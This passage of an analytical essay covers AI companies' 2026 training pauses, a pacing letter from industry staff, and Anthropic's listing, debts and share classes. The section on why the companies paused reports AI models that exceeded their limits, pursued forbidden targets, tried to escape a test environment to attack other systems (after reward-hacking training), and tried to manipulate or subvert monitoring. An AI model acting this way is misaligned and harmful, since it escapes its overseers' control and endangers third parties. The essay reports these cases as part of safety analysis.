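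The September pause was probably the most commercially damaging step, because it covered all training of OpenAI's best models while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If the pause lasted two weeks, it was about as long as the August pause. If it was still in force at the end of November, it had lasted ten weeks, long enough to use up most of a three-month lead. Without an end date, nobody outside OpenAI can narrow that range.

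OpenAI's loss on GPT-6.1 Astra cannot be estimated either. It depends on how much more customers would have paid for that model than for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI could sell in the meantime. The Gemini 4 releases probably increased the loss, since customers who wanted something newer could switch to Gemini 4.

Anthropic's summer pauses look cheap by comparison. Outside evaluations earn no revenue, so pausing them reduces revenue only if it delays a release, and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Anthropic said the evaluations had resumed. The April work may have cost more. If an engineer costs the company $1 million a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs about $38 million, or 0.3% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The new features they would otherwise have built would probably have been worth more than that.

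Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial", but he had an interest in making it sound large. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

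Market prices do not show how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and the stock was joining an index that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Whatever its effect on research, the delay did not stop the company from raising money. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its listing eleven days before the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

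### What each company would do alone

On 28 July, before either company had announced a pause, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Kaplan and Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. In akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the signatures at launch were anonymous, or nearly a quarter. This suggests that many employees saw some risk in signing even when senior colleagues had done so.

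The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that developers could slow down if they needed to. They did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

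Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers would both be better off if both slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither slows. The events of the next five weeks don't fit this very well, because OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had stopped some work without any agreement. A pause of a few weeks may be too short for a rival to gain a decisive lead. The simple version of the dilemma also leaves out the risk of continuing with agents that a developer cannot control.

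By 11 September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting. A day later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though they need not halt training. He proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
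- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In remarks reported by ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

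On 30 November both leading companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for five kinds of safety rule, including a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

| Company | What it did or promised alone | What it made conditional on others |
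|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build later ones; the delay to pretraining | Common limits on the pace of progress; a legal wait of 60 to 90 days; an international agreement |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators; regular publication of one measure of its models' ability; its pauses | Capability limits that all leading developers share |
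| Meta | The delay to Muse | Nothing, since Zuckerberg saw no need for a common slowdown |

The companies' unilateral promises mostly let outsiders see more of their work, while the measures that would slow them most depend on rivals or governments. Both companies had stopped training, though neither had promised to. In February, Anthropic had dropped its written commitment to pause, and it evidently preferred to decide case by case.

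Even the unilateral promises have weaknesses. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment to outside evaluators but says that neither company has given them full employee access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost laughably short. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas the legal wait Amodei wants would add 360 to 540 days.

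OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control, but it did not set the first limit or name anyone who would check it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's proposed measure of ability, because the company calculates it from its private code.

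The shared slowdown looked unlikely in any case. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected the idea in September and that a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China.

### Why they paused

The least flattering explanation is that both companies were repairing a faulty product. Customers avoid agents that ignore their limits, so even a developer with no social mission would have to stop and fix an agent that did. The summer pauses fit this explanation well, because both companies mainly paused work in which agents could do harm and restarted it in stages as they put new controls in place.

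Anthropic also had evidence about the fault's source. It deliberately trained a model on 80 RL environments that models could exploit by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. None of the several released models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. During the April freeze, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

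The repairs did not fully work. On 1 September OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had pursued forbidden targets in 56% of a set of tests, while Astra had done so in none. Less than three weeks later OpenAI stopped work again, and Astra's planned successor then failed because it exceeded its limits. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not shown that its models could misbehave so seriously.

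Fear of liability and regulation may also have encouraged the pauses. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote three state AI laws told developers that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay. A company can also cite a pause as evidence of reasonable care if it is later sued.

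But this explanation doesn't account for Anthropic's work in February and April, which began before the incidents became public and earned it no credit at the time. Amodei has also argued that obeying new safety laws should not protect a developer from lawsuits, a position that would be odd if his main worry were liability.

A leading company may have more reason to want regulation than to fear it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers. However, a waiting period for frontier models would apply first to Anthropic and its closest rivals.

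If the companies were returning to a safety identity, they would probably hold work back to their own disadvantage even when no accident had forced them to. Anthropic's April freeze and November delay fit, although protecting a model from thieves also protects the company's most valuable property. The 14-day wait has no obvious benefit for customers, but it is short.

The case is weaker for OpenAI, which paused each time after security breaches and had merged its safety and research organisations that summer. The breadth of its September pause is the best sign of a deeper commitment, since a narrow repair would have let most training continue. But a company may also have to stop all training if it cannot find the fault.

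Repair therefore explains most of what both companies did in the summer and what OpenAI did in September, but it does not fully explain Anthropic's voluntary delay in November. The delay served both a safety identity and a wish to influence legislation, so either could have produced it.

A better test would involve a model that works as intended and that customers want, but that endangers other people. Suppose a developer has a model that stays within its limits but could greatly speed up the building of its successor, and a rival will soon have one too. A company that pauses only to repair products would use the model at once, because it has nothing to fix. A company that fears liability would hold back only if a law or a likely lawsuit made it responsible for the danger. A company with a strong safety identity would wait, even though it might fall behind.

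Anthropic will face a milder version of this choice in January, when it decides whether its security is good enough to begin pretraining. Starting on schedule would reveal little, because a company with any of these motives could do that. A further delay while Google keeps releasing models would be hard to explain as repair or legal caution, if an outside evaluator could confirm it was real.

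## Anthropic's stock market listing and the devices meant to protect its mission

While Anthropic was private, it could choose its investors, and in 2024 it ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares. Since the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, anyone has been able to buy them. The amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe requires many small shareholders and a market where they can sell, and Anthropic now has both. Its founders prepared for the listing by rewriting the company's voting rules so that the public could own part of Anthropic without directing it.

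### What Anthropic raised and what it owes

Reports differ on how much Anthropic raised because the sale grew after the shares were priced. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more. In its closing announcement two days later, Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic therefore raised about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly three times as much as OpenAI's funding round of March 2025. At $83 a share, its outstanding shares were worth roughly $1.1 trillion.

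Anthropic was growing very fast but had no steady operating profit.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The third-quarter figures come from the prospectus as amended on 2 November, and *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026) compares them with the second quarter. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* minus the second-quarter figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the return to a loss with computing that Anthropic bought at short notice.

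Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months to 30 September is a poor measure of how its business performed. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94.3 billion of it to an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money on terms that let lenders take shares instead of repayment. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might owe them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

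The computing contracts matter far more. The 26 October prospectus showed commitments of close to $800 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The figure rose to $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment and $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment. Some of the increase may only reflect fuller disclosure, because The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic had left the table of obligations blank in October. The 2 November total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under contracts without a fixed sum.

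Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, and most of the rest runs to 2045. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. The proceeds of the listing bring this to about $250 billion, or 55% of what it must pay by the end of 2030.

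Customers will have to supply the rest. On 31 October Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. If it stayed at that level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion. Together with its savings, that would pay for the computing and leave some $140 billion for everything else. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic could not pay for the computing even if it spent nothing on anything else. Anthropic can therefore meet these bills without continuing to grow at its present speed, but not if its revenue shrinks much.

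Anthropic's large fixed bills make restraint most expensive in decisions about what to sell and to whom. Over the coming year, the company owes its suppliers an average of about $8 billion every six weeks. If it pauses training for six weeks, it can recover part of that money by using at least some of the chips to serve customers. If it withholds a product or turns customers away, it loses the income and still owes the full amount.

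Four suppliers account for about $390 billion of the commitments in the October prospectus, and all four develop AI models themselves. According to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, SpaceXAI is due up to $120.5 billion, Google $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and makes the rival Grok models. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December. These payments would total about $37 billion a year. But Anthropic relies on more suppliers than OpenAI did in 2019, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing. Losing one of the four would hurt Anthropic but might not stop it from operating.

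Anthropic also depends on a few customers. Its five largest provided $8.3 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the nine months to 30 September, though none provided more than a tenth. On average, each spent more than eight times the value of the Pentagon contract, so refusing one of them on principle would cost Anthropic far more. Many customers can also leave whenever they like.

### Five classes of shares

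Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes the company's structure as "novel". Anthropic separated votes from ownership almost completely, with three classes of shares that carry votes but no claim on the company's money. Most companies that protect their founders instead give them shares with extra votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial value |
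|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Ordinary matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

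Class N shares keep the suppliers that own them from voting. When a supplier sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and regain their votes. A public benefit fund will also hold Class N shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the fund's share of the company at 5%, which would be worth more than $50 billion at the listing price.

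Class F consists of a single share. It belongs to the "Founder LLC", a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, and carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who is still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and every other shareholder combined. The number needed falls as founders leave, so if only three remained, two would be enough.

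Public shareholders have little say over who sits on the board. Suppose it has seven seats, of which the trust fills four. Shareholders elect the other three directors by an ordinary vote, in which the Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes and everyone else has 49.9%. The founders' candidates would win all three seats even if every other shareholder voted against them.

| Who decides the seats on a seven-member board | The trust | The Founder LLC | Class A shareholders |
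|---|---|---|---|
| While the Class F share exists | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| After it lapses | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Public shareholders can't decide any board seats, whatever the board's size, because the trust fills a majority and the founders win the rest. According to the L.A. Times, the Class F share lapses about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Public shareholders would then gain real influence over a minority of the board.

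Google's founders have less durable protection because they lose votes when they sell shares. A founder whose 10% stake carries about 53% of the votes would drop to about 34% after selling half of it. An Anthropic founder who stayed at the company could sell every Class A share and keep the same vote in the Founder LLC. This removes one reason to keep a fortune in company stock, but it also means that someone with almost no money at stake could help control Anthropic.

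The structure also stops the bidder in Hart and Zingales's example. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the votes and could not replace any director. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, says the prospectus warns investors that an unwanted merger or takeover bid will be harder. A merger that the founders want would need the approval of the board as well as the shareholders, so directors chosen by the trust could still stop it.

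### The trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only part of this structure that can act against the founders. Anthropic created it in 2023, with places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. At first the trust could elect only a small part of the board. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how that share was to grow over time to a majority. The trust can now elect a majority of the board and remove the directors it elects.

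The trustees' main power is to choose the people who supervise the chief executive and can dismiss him. They don't run the company or decide when it releases a model. OpenAI gives its Foundation's safety committee the narrower but quicker power to halt a release directly.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Both had left by spring 2024. Later appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

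That criticism is accurate, but the fault may not be serious. A former central banker has experience defending unpopular decisions against people who want lower interest rates. Trustees mostly have to judge whether directors are honest and independent, which they can do without knowing how to train models. But if the directors disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees would need technical advice, and much of it would probably come from people who work for the founders.

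Under the 2023 design, trustees elect their own successors, but a large enough shareholder majority can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Ben & Jerry's independent directors also chose their own successors until the company's owner changed the eligibility rules, so the power to change the rules may matter more than the power to appoint.

At Anthropic, the founders and staff seem to hold that power. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees would apparently do this through their Class E shares. These carry votes only on special matters, and how many an employee gets depends almost entirely on how much of her stock she has pledged to charity.

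Michael Hiltzik, the columnist who wrote the L.A. Times article, asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to use their board majority to correct it. OpenAI's directors faced that situation in November 2023, when their legal power was clear but nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in such a dispute. That role could allow the dispute to be settled without mass resignations, but it also means that the trust can restrain the founders only if enough employees support the trust or stay neutral.

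Tying those votes to charitable pledges is a clever way to favour staff who care about more than their own wealth. But these staff aren't independent of the founders, because they still work for them and many joined because they admired them. Nor does a pledge remove the financial motive, since an employee who has promised her shares to malaria charities still has a good reason to want a high share price.

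### The prospectus as an identity claim

Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The L.A. Times counted 42 uses of the phrase in the 318-page October prospectus. The count proves little, because lawyers repeat any term they have defined. Anthropic also warns that it cannot promise to achieve this purpose.

The stable wording of Anthropic's stated purpose is better evidence. Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. The first, from 2021, committed Anthropic to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced this aim with humanity's long-term benefit, and the prospectus uses nearly the same words. OpenAI rewrote the mission in its tax returns much more often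 over the same years. But Anthropic's statement is easy to keep because it is very broad, and the company did not have to change it when it dropped its promise to pause training.

The most distinctive claim is a warning to investors that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the passage from the September draft. Anthropic doesn't offer the reassurance Google's founders gave investors in 2004, that restraint would make the company better off in the end. Because of the warning, shareholders who later complain about a costly decision will have trouble claiming they didn't expect it.

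The same draft lists the company's culture among its advantages and describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". That description fits the founders' original case for building frontier models. It also suggests that Anthropic rarely has to choose between capability and safety, although the company had delayed its next round of pretraining for security reasons.

The founders also included advice from several partners, quoted by The Irish Times: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth." This is sensible for a company that wants to stay free to slow down, because investors who pay a very high share price expect very fast growth, and anything less looks like failure. Some of Anthropic's backers had hoped in August for a valuation of $2 trillion or more. The final price valued the company at well below that, but was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic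 had set eight days earlier. Investors had asked for several times as many shares as were on sale, so Anthropic probably could have charged more. But banks often leave room for the price to rise, so this is only weak evidence that the founders followed the advice.

thezvi thinks the prospectus makes Anthropic sound too much like a normal company. In his view, it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. One such sentence, quoted in the L.A. Times, warns of disaster if AI systems are "not developed and deployed responsibly", without mentioning who might do this. Anthropic is more direct elsewhere. It admits that its own models have become better at getting around the systems meant to control them, and that some have tried to "manipulate or subvert" monitoring.

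The caution may have an innocent explanation, since shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus and lawyers therefore remove promises that a company might not keep. The prospectus disclosed the delay to pretraining, which didn't depend on any rival doing the same, so Anthropic's conduct was already stricter than its general statements. That supports thezvi's complaint that Anthropic understates its willingness to bear costs, but it doesn't show how much the company would bear next time.

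Two of thezvi's other points are harder to explain as legal caution. He reports that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't otherwise slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. He also describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using its models to build better models. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Five weeks after publishing that plan, Amodei asked Congress to limit recursive self-improvement. He can pursue the technology while no law restricts it and ask for a law that would bind everyone without contradicting himself. But investors have just paid $93.5 billion for shares in a company that expects to lose without that technology. If Congress refuses, the plan commits Anthropic to joining the race he has warned about.

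### The case for shielding the founders, and its limits

Hiltzik thinks investors have to trust that seven people will always do the right thing. If management proved unequal to the task, he argues, shareholders could do nothing. He cites Google as a precedent. Within seven years of its listing, US regulators charged it with deceiving users about their privacy, despite its motto.

The prospectus defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A better argument is that Anthropic's directors do not have to fear a shareholder campaign to replace them. Suppose the company delayed a model by three months and its market value fell by 5%, or about $55 billion. If it had ordinary shares, the directors could expect such a campaign and might avoid the delay for that reason. Dividing control among seven founders is also safer than giving it to one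 person, and The Straits Times points out that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk.

But some shareholders press for more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. A structure that silences investors who want higher profits also silences those who want fewer harms. At Anthropic, a shareholder vote on policy of the kind Hart and Zingales proposed would pass only if the founders agreed with it.

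The founders have strong financial interests in the company. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the listing and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If the share price fell by 5%, a founder's $18 billion holding would lose $900 million in value, but only $180 million of that would come from the shares the founder had not pledged.

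Under the pledge, most of any increase in the founders' wealth is supposed to go to charity. This weakens personal greed as a motive but partly replaces it with a charitable reason to seek profit. Anthropic's founders can now defend a profitable contract, at least to themselves, as a way to fund good works. Eldar and Ørberg thought OpenAI could make that argument more easily.

### Pressures that votes cannot stop

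The structure is weaker against pressures that don't work through votes. The computing suppliers that hold Class N shares can't elect a director, but Anthropic still has to pay them.

Staff wealth is a second gap. After a listing, employees can see the value of their shares daily and sell them once any restrictions end. This could help the mission, because a researcher who has made her fortune can object or resign without worrying about money. It could also lead the early employees who best remember why the company exists to leave. Recruits who hope to get rich from a listing will find OpenAI more attractive until it lists its own shares, so Anthropic may have to rely more on its mission or higher pay to attract people.

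Rapid hiring can also dilute employees' commitment to Anthropic's mission. thezvi cites a headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September, or one founder for every 760 employees. The Founder LLC can decide who sits on the board, but seven people can't personally explain the company to that many colleagues. The extent of the dilution depends on whom Anthropic recruits and how it trains them, and Anthropic can't control either through a class of shares. With more than $100 billion of new money, it can also afford to hire faster.

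The founders may also change their minds. They did so before Anthropic had public shareholders, when they accepted money from the Gulf in 2025 and gave up the promise to pause in February 2026. Neither a takeover threat nor a shareholder revolt contributed to those decisions, so the new share classes would not have prevented them. Google is an example over a longer period, since Page and Brin still held about half the votes when it deleted its weapons pledge.

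If the founders again decide that the mission requires less caution, the trust will have to judge whether they are right. The founders will make the familiar argument that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. They know the technology better than the trustees do, and Anthropic already has $900 billion of computing on order. The trustees can replace most of the board if they disagree, but they have not yet publicly opposed the founders on anything.
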